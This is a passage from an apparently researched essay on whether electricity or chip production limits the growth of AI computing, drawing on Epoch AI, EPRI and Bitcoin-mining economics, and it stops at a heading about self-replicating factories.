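The network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches). That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for the buildings.

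The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI estimated a batch of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from a study in which the largest useful batch grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the run would need an update every 0.27 seconds, the exchange would take almost as long as the calculation, and training could take nearly twice as long. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds the signal needs to travel. However, Epoch AI chose a hard case. Much of the work in training current models is generating text and practicing tasks, which is easier to spread out.

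Companies have started to split training runs across sites on a limited scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale sites that could share a training run.

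Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single large sites, because a network adds points of failure and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. The largest single sites have kept growing since then, which supports this prediction. Spreading a training run across sites lets a company use spare power in many places but doesn't add to the total supply. The 23 plants were also only a proxy for where power might be available, and Epoch AI doubted that those particular plants would have that much to spare.

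### Data centers in orbit

Elon Musk wants to avoid local limits on electricity by putting data centers in orbit. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight, so they need few batteries and no grid connection. In the March 2026 interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarized Musk's argument that power in space is nearly free, that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth, and that the lack of repair crews matters less because chips seldom fail after an initial period.

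Dylan Patel replied that electricity is too small a cost to justify putting chips in space. Owning an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50, so free power would save about 10 cents an hour. But a company would have to test the chips on Earth, take them apart, launch them and start them again, which Patel thinks would take about six extra months, or 10 percent of their useful life. Spreading the same cost over 54 months instead of 60 adds about 16 cents an hour, which is more than free power would save, before counting the cost of the rocket or the satellite.

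Patel also objected that no technician in orbit could replug or replace the many chips that fail early. He added that networking already makes up 15 to 20 percent of a cluster's cost, and that satellites would need lasers more expensive than the mass-produced links in data centers. By the host's figure, Starlink satellites exchange data at 100 gigabits a second, which is slower than the connection each GPU in a rack of 72 needs.

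The most important objection to orbital data centers is that they don't add any chips. If factories limit compute, each chip sent to space leaves one fewer to run on the ground. Patel expects orbital data centers to make sense eventually, once factories make enough chips and land and energy become scarce, but "not this decade."

Patel's argument about cost is strong as long as a company can get power somewhere on Earth at twice the usual price. It is weaker if the obstacle is permission, because a developer can't get past a ban by paying more for electricity. The votes of 2026 make Musk's point about permits more plausible than it was in March, but data centers in orbit would have to be better than sites in Finland, India and Australia as well as Ohio.

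### When the limit would be global

Electricity would limit compute everywhere only if the world's power plants produced too little, or if nobody could add new ones fast enough. Total generation is far from short. China, the United States, India and the Gulf states together produced about 16,500 TWh in 2023. If AI data centers reach 60 GW at the end of 2026 and use 60 to 80 percent of that on average, they will use 315 to 420 TWh a year, or around 2 percent of those countries' output.

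The speed of new construction is a harder test. If AI's site load kept doubling every year, its growth would need this much electricity:

| Year | New site load | Electricity needed for it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 160 to 210 TWh |
| 2027 | 60 GW | 315 to 420 TWh |
| 2028 | 120 GW | 630 to 840 TWh |
| 2029 | 240 GW | 1,260 to 1,680 TWh |

Fishman says China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire annual consumption, which is about 500 TWh. That is two or three times what AI's worldwide growth requires in 2026. By 2029, AI would need about three times what China now adds each year. Patel thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of generating capacity a year. If much of it were wind and solar and it averaged 20 percent of its nameplate output, it would produce about 1,750 TWh a year, just enough for the last row.

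Chip fabrication would probably limit the growth of AI compute before then. If half of the world's EUV machines made AI chips in 2029, they could produce enough chips to use about 105 GW of site load, not 240 GW. Running those chips would take 550 to 740 TWh more electricity a year, somewhat more than China now adds each year for all purposes.

Export controls mostly keep the most advanced chips out of China, the country that adds the most electricity, so those chips depend mainly on the electricity supply that the rest of the world can add. A site load of 105 GW would require about 125 GW of reliable generating capacity in one year, slightly more than all the gas turbine capacity that Siemens Energy expects the world to add annually. Solar panels, engines, fuel cells and spare grid capacity would have to supply most of the 125 GW, because ordinary customers want most of the turbines.

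A developer can avoid a slow permit or a congested transmission line by building elsewhere, but turbines and large transformers come from a few manufacturers that sell to many countries. A company that moves a project from Virginia to Finland joins the same order queue. If electricity ever limits total compute outside China, a shortage of this equipment is a more likely cause than a shortage of fuel or land.

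## How do gains in computing per watt move the limit?

A company that is waiting for a turbine or a transformer can still get more computing out of the electricity it already has by buying better chips:

compute = power × performance per watt

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading AI chips double their performance per watt about every two years. At that pace, a company with a fixed power supply could increase its compute by 40% each year if it kept replacing old chips with new ones, but it would need more power to grow faster.

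Compute has been growing much faster than that. In the year to November 2026, it grew by a factor of 2.6 and the power it needed by a factor of about 1.9, so better chips accounted for only half a doubling out of about 1.4 doublings. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the pace looks steady. The split was similar at OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI, tripled its data-center power in 2025 while its compute grew by a factor of about four.

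By the same arithmetic, if developers could increase their power supply by only 50 percent a year, compute could still grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

A training run can also draw less power by taking longer. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, starts with training compute that grows fourfold each year. It divides this by 1.26 for longer runs and by 1.4 for better chips, which leaves power growing 2.27-fold each year. Companies can't keep lengthening their runs, because the longest already take more than 100 days and they would fall behind competitors.

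### Wafers per gigawatt

The same compute can be counted from the factory's side:

compute = wafers × performance per wafer

Both equations describe the same chips, so combining them gives:

wafers per gigawatt = performance per gigawatt ÷ performance per wafer

How better chips move the limit depends on whether computing per watt or computing per wafer improves more. Suppose a new design does 40 percent more computing per watt but only 20 percent more per wafer. Each gigawatt then needs 17 percent more wafers, which makes chip fabrication more likely to be the limit. If the two gains were swapped, each gigawatt would need 14 percent fewer wafers, and electricity would be more likely to be the limit.

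Performance cancels out of the ratio, leaving the power that one wafer's chips draw. Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt means that the chips from one wafer, with the equipment around them, need about 18 kilowatts. Disputes about how fast a chip is therefore don't affect the direction of the shift. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, for example, claims that Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. But Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, used early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave and found a gain of about two times over the latest Blackwell at ordinary speeds, and about four times when each user gets 200 tokens a second. The tenfold gain appeared only in a comparison with Blackwell's software from 2025.

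Nvidia's GPUs are easy to compare because, for several generations, their main dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) have been close to the largest a lithography machine can print. The A100 and H100 have one main die, and Blackwell and Rubin have two. The table uses rated power from Epoch AI for the older chips and from EPRI for Blackwell. Hashrate Index, a website about computing hardware, lists two power settings for Rubin. For every chip, the table assumes the other computing equipment draws 74 percent as much power as the GPUs, Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell racks.

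| GPU | Rated power | Large dies | Watts per die | Dies per GW of critical IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 1 | 400 | 1.43 million |
| H100 | 700 W | 1 | 700 | 0.82 million |
| Blackwell (B200) | 1,000 W | 2 | 500 | 1.15 million |
| Rubin, low setting | 1,800 W | 2 | 900 | 0.64 million |
| Rubin, high setting | 2,300 W | 2 | 1,150 | 0.50 million |

Blackwell moved the limit toward chips. It is 127 percent faster than the H100 but uses twice as much silicon, so performance per die rose only about 14 percent. Performance per watt rose about 60 percent, so a gigawatt of Blackwell needs 40 percent more large dies than a gigawatt of H100s. Rubin moves the limit back toward power. Nvidia rates it at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for training with 4-bit numbers, from the same number of dies, but at only 1.5 to 1.9 times the performance per watt. A gigawatt of Rubin therefore needs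 about half as many large dies as a gigawatt of Blackwell.

The longer trend is toward power as the limit. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, so a square millimeter of silicon drew about the same power however many transistors it held. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* explains that this pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down when lower voltages began to cause too much leakage and too many errors. Since then, denser silicon has usually meant more watts per wafer. Blackwell was an exception because Nvidia made it on the same generation of TSMC's technology as the H100 and got its extra speed largely by using more silicon.

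Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers may also be too high, judging by the dies in the table. A lithography machine prints an area of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, and a wafer has room for about 60 whole dies of nearly that size. The large dies for a gigawatt of Rubin would therefore fit on 8,000 to 11,000 wafers. Faulty dies and the other N3 chips in each rack, such as CPUs and network switches, add to this, but a fivefold increase seems high. If the true figure were 25,000 wafers, a gigawatt would need about 2.4 EUV machines instead of 3.4, and chip production could grow for longer before running out of machines.

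A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs needs fewer logic wafers than a gigawatt of Blackwell, but roughly as many memory wafers. Blackwell has about 190 gigabytes of HBM per kilowatt of GPU power and Rubin has only 125 to 160, but Rubin's newer memory takes up to a third more wafer area per bit. Rubin Ultra, with about four times as much HBM as Rubin, will need more memory wafers per gigawatt unless its power also quadruples. If memory limits the number of chips, Rubin's smaller need for logic wafers won't move the limit toward power.

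### Running more chips more slowly

An owner short of power can also run the same chips more slowly. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A slower clock can work at a lower voltage, so as a rough rule, power falls with the cube of speed. By that rule, a chip running 10 percent slower uses about 27 percent less power.

Slowing the GPUs to 90 percent speed lets the site power 18 percent more of them, for a gain of 6 or 7 percent in computing. GPUs draw about 57 percent of the power that reaches the computing equipment, and the other equipment's draw stays about the same when they slow down, so the power needed for each GPU and its share of that equipment falls by only about 16 percent. If GPUs were the only load, the owner could power 37 percent more of them and get 23 percent more computing.

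Slowing chips to fit more racks within the same power supply is an expensive way to add compute. At Bernstein's prices, 18 percent more racks for a gigawatt site would cost about $6 billion, while the same added compute from a new site would cost about $3 billion. Slowing the chips therefore makes sense only for an owner who can't get more power soon and whose building has room for the extra racks.

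The cube rule implies an elasticity of substitution between chips and power of about 0.36 near full speed, close to the 0.3 in the earlier example of partial substitution. The real trade-off depends on the chip and the task. Chips stop working below a certain voltage, which limits how much power can be saved by slowing them down. But when a chip serves only a few users at a time, it spends much of its time waiting for memory, so slowing the processor reduces its output less than the rule implies.

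Rubin's two power settings offer the same choice between computing per chip and computing per gigawatt. By the cube rule, each chip is about 9 percent faster at 2.3 kilowatts, but the 1.8-kilowatt setting gives about 7 percent more computing per gigawatt. The higher setting suits a buyer who is short of chips, and the lower one suits a buyer who is short of power. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by the bank KeyBanc that Nvidia raised Rubin's rated power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That would be odd if most customers were short of power, but Nvidia reportedly did it mainly to stay ahead of a rival chip from AMD.

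### Replace or keep?

Suppose a data center is full of H100s and its owner can't get any more power. Each Blackwell GPU uses as much power as 1.43 H100s and does the work of 2.27, so replacing 1.43 H100s with one Blackwell adds the work of 0.84 H100s. The other 63 percent of the Blackwell's work replaces what the removed chips did. If the Blackwell went into an empty powered slot elsewhere, the H100s could keep running and it would add the work of all 2.27 H100s.

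The share that counts as a real gain is 1 − 1/R, where R is the new chip's performance per watt divided by the old one's.

| Swap | R | Share of the new chip's work that is a net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell for H100, raw calculations | 1.6 | 37% |
| Blackwell for A100, raw calculations | 2.9 | 65% |
| Blackwell for H100, serving a large model at 100 tokens a second per user | 14 | 93% |

The last row takes Patel's estimate that Blackwell is about 20 times faster than the H100 at this task and adjusts it for Blackwell's higher power use. An AI company that mostly serves large models quickly therefore has much more reason to replace its H100s than it would based on raw speeds alone.

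If rent followed raw speed, then at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, replacing H100s with Blackwell GPUs would bring in about $1.97 an hour more for each new GPU. That is barely more than the $1.84 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate it costs to own a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's racks, including electricity and the building. A Blackwell GPU in an empty slot would bring in about $5.30 an hour.

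How long old chips stay in use therefore depends on how scarce new ones are. The investor Michael Burry has argued that newer AI chips make old ones worthless within three years. Patel calculates that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026, when Blackwell is common, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin is. Instead, AI companies were signing new two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40. They could also earn more from each chip than before, since newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run.

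Those contracts would keep the H100s in use until 2028 or 2029. A buyer who could easily get Blackwells would have little reason to commit to a chip two generations old, so the contracts point to a chip shortage in early 2026, though buyers also got powered buildings with the H100s. Nvidia's production plans also point to a shortage. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, although Rubin does much more computing per watt. They expected this partly because Rubin was new, but buyers who were mainly short of power would have had good reason to wait for it.

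### Can performance per watt keep rising 40 percent a year?

The estimate of 40 percent a year is based on only nine widely used chips, and the plausible range is 30 to 60 percent. An earlier estimate from 47 GPUs sold between 2010 and 2023 found 26 percent. Blackwell, released about two years after the H100, improved on its efficiency by about 27 percent a year. Google's TPU v6 is 67 percent more efficient than a version released about a year earlier. If efficiency improved by 26 percent a year instead of 40, power would have to grow 2.1 times a year instead of 1.9 to support compute growth of 2.6 times a year.

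Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second on leading GPUs rose about 20 percent a year. The rest came from specialized circuits and from less precise numbers, which take less energy to store, move and multiply. The A100 was built mainly for 16-bit numbers, the H100 for 8-bit and Rubin for 4-bit, according to Patel. EPRI estimates that if training moved to 8-bit numbers over five years, average efficiency growth would rise from 33 to 52 percent a year. But chip makers can't keep halving the number of bits for long, because Rubin already has a mode that stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in about 3 bits.

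GPUs are also only part of the load. The full breakdown of Epoch AI's estimate for AI data centers at their peak is:

| Use of electricity | Share of the site's power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses and lighting | 29% |

If a new GPU did 40 percent more computing per watt but the equipment around it needed as much power per calculation as before, the site's computing per watt would rise by only about 20 percent. So far the other equipment seems to have improved nearly as fast as the GPUs, since OpenAI got about a third more computing per watt in 2025.

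Better cooling offers a limited gain. Reducing the ratio of total site power to computing power from 1.4 to 1.2 would let a site run 17 percent more computing equipment on the same power, but this is a one-time gain. Rubin can use coolant at 45 degrees Celsius, so a building designed for it could do without chillers. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies have already made the biggest past savings, which came from moving work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers.

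### Does better efficiency raise demand?

More efficient chips would probably ease a power shortage, despite the common objection that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. How much more they use depends on how much cheaper computing becomes. At Bernstein's costs, electricity is about a seventh of a site's yearly cost, so a chip that needed 29 percent less electricity per calculation, and was otherwise the same, would cut the cost of computing by only about 4 percent. Buyers would have to respond by using 40 percent more computing for power use to stay level, which is hard to believe.

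New chips usually cost less per calculation, as well as using less energy. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which lowers the cost per calculation by 23 percent. If buyers respond by using over 40 percent more computing, the increase outweighs the gain in computing per watt and total power use rises. The lower cost makes a response that large much more plausible, though nobody has measured the response well.

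EPRI notes that every large American cloud company announced much higher AI investment for 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January that it could train good models with about a tenth of the usual compute. The companies might have done this anyway, so better evidence is that efficiency gains have not satisfied existing demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while compute grew 2.6 times. Yet in June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

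When power is the limit, an owner whose chips do 40 percent more computing per watt will use the saved power to run more chips, even if the price of compute doesn't fall, because customers are already waiting. Compute then rises by the full 40 percent and power use stays the same. Efficiency lowers power use only if chips, money or customers are the limit.

### Is power now the limit?

CSIS's paper on what it calls Watt's Law claims that electricity, "not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how fast companies can deploy AI compute. Under this law, AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. This is nearly the same as the first equation above, which holds whether or not power is scarce. The equation for wafers is just as true, and someone could use it to argue that silicon sets the bound.

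CSIS gives reasons to care about efficiency but little evidence about whether electricity is scarce. It cites the Aurora supercomputer, which draws about 39 megawatts, and a statement by ASML that energy use "could" limit training. Aurora is an example of a large load, and ASML's statement is a warning about the future.

The behavior of buyers and sellers in 2026 fits the claim poorly. Companies kept old chips and paid more for them, Blackwell was expected to outsell the more efficient Rubin, and Nvidia reportedly raised Rubin's power instead of lowering it. Some parts of the chip supply chain also had little spare capacity. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. AI companies could take more logic wafers from other industries, but getting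 more memory and packaging required new capacity.

CSIS's claim is more likely to be true of 2027. Rubin needs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much power as Blackwell for the same number of large dies. As Nvidia moves its production to Rubin, the chips made from the available logic wafers will therefore need about twice as much power, even if TSMC adds no capacity. A memory shortage is the main thing that could prevent this, because it would keep some of those dies from becoming finished chips.

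## What does Bitcoin mining show about computing limited by electricity?

If chips keep drawing more power per wafer, AI could come to resemble Bitcoin mining. Miners can usually buy as many machines as they want, so the price of electricity mostly determines which machines run. But miners also faced a chip shortage in 2021.

### A race for a fixed number of coins

Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's shared record of payments. They add payments in batches called blocks and compete to add each one. A machine runs the block's data and an arbitrary number through a scrambling function, then checks whether the result falls below a threshold. Nobody knows a faster method than trying numbers at random. Each try is called a hash, and miners measure a machine's speed in terahashes (trillions of hashes) per second, or TH/s.

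The first miner to succeed receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees that users pay. According to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026), the fees are less than 1 percent of the total. Each day miners find about 144 blocks, so they compete for about 450 new coins.

The software keeps that number steady. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it resets the threshold so that the machines then running will again need ten minutes per block on average. The difficulty, which measures how hard the guessing is, rises when miners add machines and falls when they switch machines off. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, reduce the result to one line:

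pay per TH/s = value of the coins ÷ total hashing speed

If miners double their total speed, they get the same number of coins, so each machine earns half as much. On November 27, 2026, difficulty rose 7.61 percent and revenue per unit of speed fell 7.08 percent, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The extra machines make the network more expensive to attack, but they don't increase miners' total earnings. *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, by Ma, Gans and Tourky, shows that the difficulty rule doesn't save resources either, because it affects only how long payments take to process, while free entry determines how much computing miners use.

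### The break-even price of electricity

Suppose a machine uses E joules per terahash. A watt is one joule per second, so each TH/s draws E watts, which comes to 0.024 × E kilowatt-hours a day. If each TH/s earns R dollars a day, the machine covers its electricity as long as the price per kilowatt-hour is below:

break-even price = R ÷ (0.024 × E)

*Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bitcoin miners earned an average of about $0.05 a day per terahash per second (TH/s) in 2025. A machine that uses 20 joules per terahash needs 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day for each TH/s, so it broke even on electricity at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

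Miners' pay has since fallen sharply. Bitcoin's price dropped from about $58,900 on November 30, 2026, to $44,593 on December 5 (the latter figure is from Hashrate Index). *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that miners earned a record low of $0.019 per TH/s on December 6. The same machine now breaks even at 4 cents. The table applies the formula to five Bitmain models, using efficiencies from Belov and from D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026).

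| Machine | Joules per terahash | Break-even price at 2025 pay | Break-even price on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S23 Hydro | 9.5 | 21.9 cents | 8.4 cents |
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 15.4 cents | 5.9 cents |
| S21 | 17.5 | 11.9 cents | 4.5 cents |
| S19K Pro | 23 | 9.1 cents | 3.4 cents |
| S19 Pro | 29.5 | 7.1 cents | 2.7 cents |

Harper and colleagues estimate that miners pay 4.8 cents on average for electricity. At that price, every machine in the table earned enough to cover its electricity in 2025, but only the top two did in December 2026. The formula leaves out repairs, extra cooling and the cost of the machine, so a miner needs somewhat cheaper electricity to make a profit.

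### Entry and exit

A miner who already owns a machine will run it as long as its revenue covers the electricity, but a miner deciding whether to buy one also needs to recover the purchase price. Prat and Walter show that these two decisions put a ceiling on a machine's revenue. Miners buy new machines only when revenue is high enough to cover both costs over the machine's life, and the added machines then push revenue back down. Below the ceiling nobody buys, but existing machines keep running because they can only mine and have little resale value when mining is unprofitable.

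The ceiling falls over time because machines improve. Prat and Walter estimate that the cost of a given hashing speed more than halved each year between late 2014 and early 2017. Their model, with only two numbers adjusted to fit the data, predicted the network's total speed from the value of the mining reward and stayed close to the actual speed for most of that period. It was less accurate around the scheduled halving of new coins in July 2016, which miners expected but the model did not include. The model also assumes that nobody switches off a machine, so the speed it predicts never falls.

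The actual speed fell in 2026. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that by late July, difficulty was 19.9 percent below its November 2025 peak. Harper and colleagues estimated in August that existing machines had a total speed of about 1,150 million TH/s, but that only 915 million TH/s was running. The machines that made up the other fifth were unprofitable, under repair, in transit or off for the summer.

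The oldest machines stop first. In August, machines that use 25 to 38 joules per terahash broke even at an average of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, just under the typical price of power. Their break-even price rose above the typical price when Bitcoin jumped late in the month, and some of them probably restarted. Shutdowns help the remaining miners by lowering the difficulty of mining. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026) reports that difficulty was cut by 10 percent in June and that average pay then rose 2.8 percent in July, though Bitcoin's average price rose only 0.7 percent.

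With a fifth of all machines idle, another machine is worth almost nothing to a miner who pays an average price for power, as one would expect if electricity were the limit. But miners are short specifically of electricity cheap enough for their machines, whereas AI companies could pay far more than the usual price and still had to wait for a connection.

The difference also affects how each industry responds to a strained grid. In Texas, many miners switch off on summer afternoons because the grid's transmission charges depend on how much electricity a customer uses at peak demand. An S21 XP earned about $59 for each megawatt-hour it used in early December, so its owner loses little by switching it off for an hour. AI capacity on a long contract earns about 20 times as much per megawatt-hour, so its owner has much less reason to switch off.

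### After China's ban

A miner paying 3 cents per kilowatt-hour can profit from machines that a miner paying 5 cents has to switch off. Mining needs very little data and no nearby customers, so it can go to stranded power, which is electricity that can't easily reach other buyers. In June 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, which forced a large part of the industry to move at once. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked each country's share of the network's hashing speed.

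| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | September 2021 to January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | not given | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The first two columns come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, the third from Blockworks and the last from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China's share was falling well before the ban, while energy-rich Kazakhstan's share rose almost sixfold.

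The August figures overstate how much mining had moved. When 46 percent of the machines stop, every other country's share rises by 85 percent even if no machines move. This effect alone would have raised the United States from 16.8 to 31 percent and Kazakhstan from 8.2 to 15 percent, which accounts for most of their gains. The following months are better evidence of relocation, when the network's total speed reached a new record. By then about a fifth of mining was in China again, much of it hidden from the government.

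A ban in the country that mined the most Bitcoin therefore delayed the network's growth by only a few months. AI projects forced to move by local bans would relocate more slowly than miners, because AI chips need expensive buildings with elaborate cooling, while mining machines can run in simple sheds.

### When machines were scarce

In 2021, before and after the ban, machines were often the scarce input. Bitcoin's price had risen several times over within a year, manufacturers couldn't fill their orders, and machines sold for far more than they cost to make. Prices could rise so far because a miner's income after electricity grows faster than revenue. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that uses 20 joules per terahash and earns 5 cents a day per TH/s has 2.6 cents left after electricity. If revenue doubles, it has 7.6 cents left, nearly three times as much. Early owners keep that extra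 income until their rivals' machines arrive.

Prat and Walter's data end in March 2017, but they contain smaller episodes of the same kind. When Bitcoin's price jumped 30 percent or more in a day, pay rose above the ceiling because new machines took time to make and deliver. It always came down quickly because miners added machines, not because Bitcoin's price fell. *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020), another theoretical model, similarly finds that a market with more friction in the supply of machines ends up with fewer of them.

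After China banned Bitcoin mining and the mining difficulty adjusted, a machine elsewhere earned up to 85 percent more than before, which made machines still more valuable to anyone with power. Owners in China had machines but no legal place to plug them in. In the same year, machines could therefore be scarce in one country while powered sites were scarce in another.

AI in 2026 resembles Bitcoin mining in 2021 more than mining in 2026. Short rental contracts for AI chips cost several times as much as long ones, and owners keep old chips running. The AI shortage should last longer, though, because making many more AI chips will require new fabs, whereas makers of mining machines can buy wafers from existing ones.

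### What AI companies pay for the same power

Since 2024 miners with large grid connections have been leasing sites to AI companies, and the contracts show what AI will pay for power that could have gone to mining. Contracts with published figures include:

| Owner and site | Date | IT capacity | Term | Contract value | Rent per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | August 2025 | 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.9 million |
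| Hut 8, Beacon Point | May 2026 | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $1.9 million |
| CleanSpark | mid-2026 | 175 MW | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $1.9 million |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | July 2026 | 401 MW | 20 years | $19 billion | $2.4 million |

The tenant at Lake Mariner is the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google guarantees $3.2 billion of its rent, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). Hut 8 (2026) describes its tenant only as a company with a high credit rating. The CleanSpark figures are from *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) by VanEck, an investment firm that has money in bitcoin. Anthropic will use the Kentucky site.

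At 2025 mining revenue rates, a miner running one megawatt of S21 XP machines on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would have had about $0.9 million a year left after paying for electricity. At early December 2026 rates, the miner would have had less than $0.1 million a year left. The cost of the machines also has to come out of that money.

An AI landlord has to put up a building, and TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and site in Kentucky, according to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a filing with the state's utility regulator. If TeraWulf financed this over 20 years at 10 percent interest, the payments would be $1.0 million to $1.2 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, leaving about $1.2 million to $1.3 million. The grid connection has to be larger than the IT capacity. Hut 8, for example, has 1,330 MW of utility capacity for 949 MW of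 leased IT capacity. At that ratio, TeraWulf would have about $0.9 million a year left per megawatt of grid capacity.

So AI leaves the owner over ten times as much as mining did in December, but only about as much as mining did in 2025 before subtracting the cost of the machines. Falling mining income therefore explains a good part of the rush to AI. In December 2025, total costs exceeded revenue at most listed miners, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025). AI leases also offer a fixed income for 10 to 20 years, which mining can't. Morgan Stanley estimated in March that 15-year leases with yields of 15 percent create about $15 of value per watt, as Lichtenberg reports.

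Not all of these deals involve converting a Bitcoin mine. TeraWulf already mined at Lake Mariner, but Beacon Point is a new site, and Hawesville is a former aluminum smelter, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Reusing the smelter's transmission equipment lets TeraWulf avoid the wait for a grid connection, but construction still takes time, and the first capacity won't open until late 2027, well over a year after the lease.

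Grid access without a building can be cheap. VanEck reported in July that the miner MARA was paying about $600 million for land in Texas that should have a gigawatt of grid access by October 2027 and another gigawatt later. Even if only the first gigawatt arrives, the one-time price is $0.6 million per megawatt, a quarter of a year's rent at Hawesville. If connections were the scarcest part of an AI site, the seller should have been able to charge more. The low price may reflect doubts about when the power will arrive, and Texas paused new data-center approvals a few weeks later.

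### Where the precedent fails

Miners' total income doesn't depend on how much computing they do. In July 2026 miners worldwide earned about $28.5 million a day, according to VanEck, or $10.4 billion a year. If their machines used 20 joules per terahash on average, they drew about 18 GW. One gigawatt of AI capacity brought in about as much per year at long-term contract prices.

Another gigawatt of mining raises miners' total costs without producing more coins, while another gigawatt of AI capacity does additional work that customers pay for, such as answering questions, writing code or training a larger model. Rents fall only if supply grows faster than demand, and the rising rents for old chips suggest it hadn't by spring 2026.

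Mining machines also cost much less per megawatt than AI servers. At 2025 mining revenue, an S21 XP earned about $3,300 a year after electricity costs. A buyer who wanted to recover the price within three years could pay at most about $10,000, or $2.7 million per megawatt. Anthropic's servers in Kentucky will cost about $10 billion, or $25 million per megawatt. Even so, Prat and Walter (2021) found in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* that miners had spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment.

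Electricity costs 4 to 5 percent of the rent for AI compute, whereas at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour it cost about 85 percent of what an S21 XP Bitcoin mining machine earned in early December. For AI owners to spend as much on power as on everything else, the cost of a gigawatt site would have to fall from $50 billion to about $3 billion, the cost of six years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Even free chips wouldn't lower it that far, because the land, building, power equipment and cooling cost about $15 billion, though these last longer than six years.

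The break-even formula also works for AI chips. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, its income would cover its electricity at any price up to about $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 26 times the break-even price for an S21 XP. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its rent would have to fall below about 9 cents an hour before the owner would save money by switching it off. Rent would fall that far only if chips were plentiful and demand had stopped outgrowing supply.

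## Could automated factories remove the limit on chips?

Chips would become plentiful if the industry that makes them could replicate itself quickly. In a self-replicating industry, robots and machines make all the parts of more robots, machines, fabs and power plants, so growth no longer depends on hiring and training people. No industry works this way yet. The main estimates are that such an industry could double about once a year, more than twice as fast as ASML plans to expand its output of EUV machines.

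### From von Neumann to robot factories

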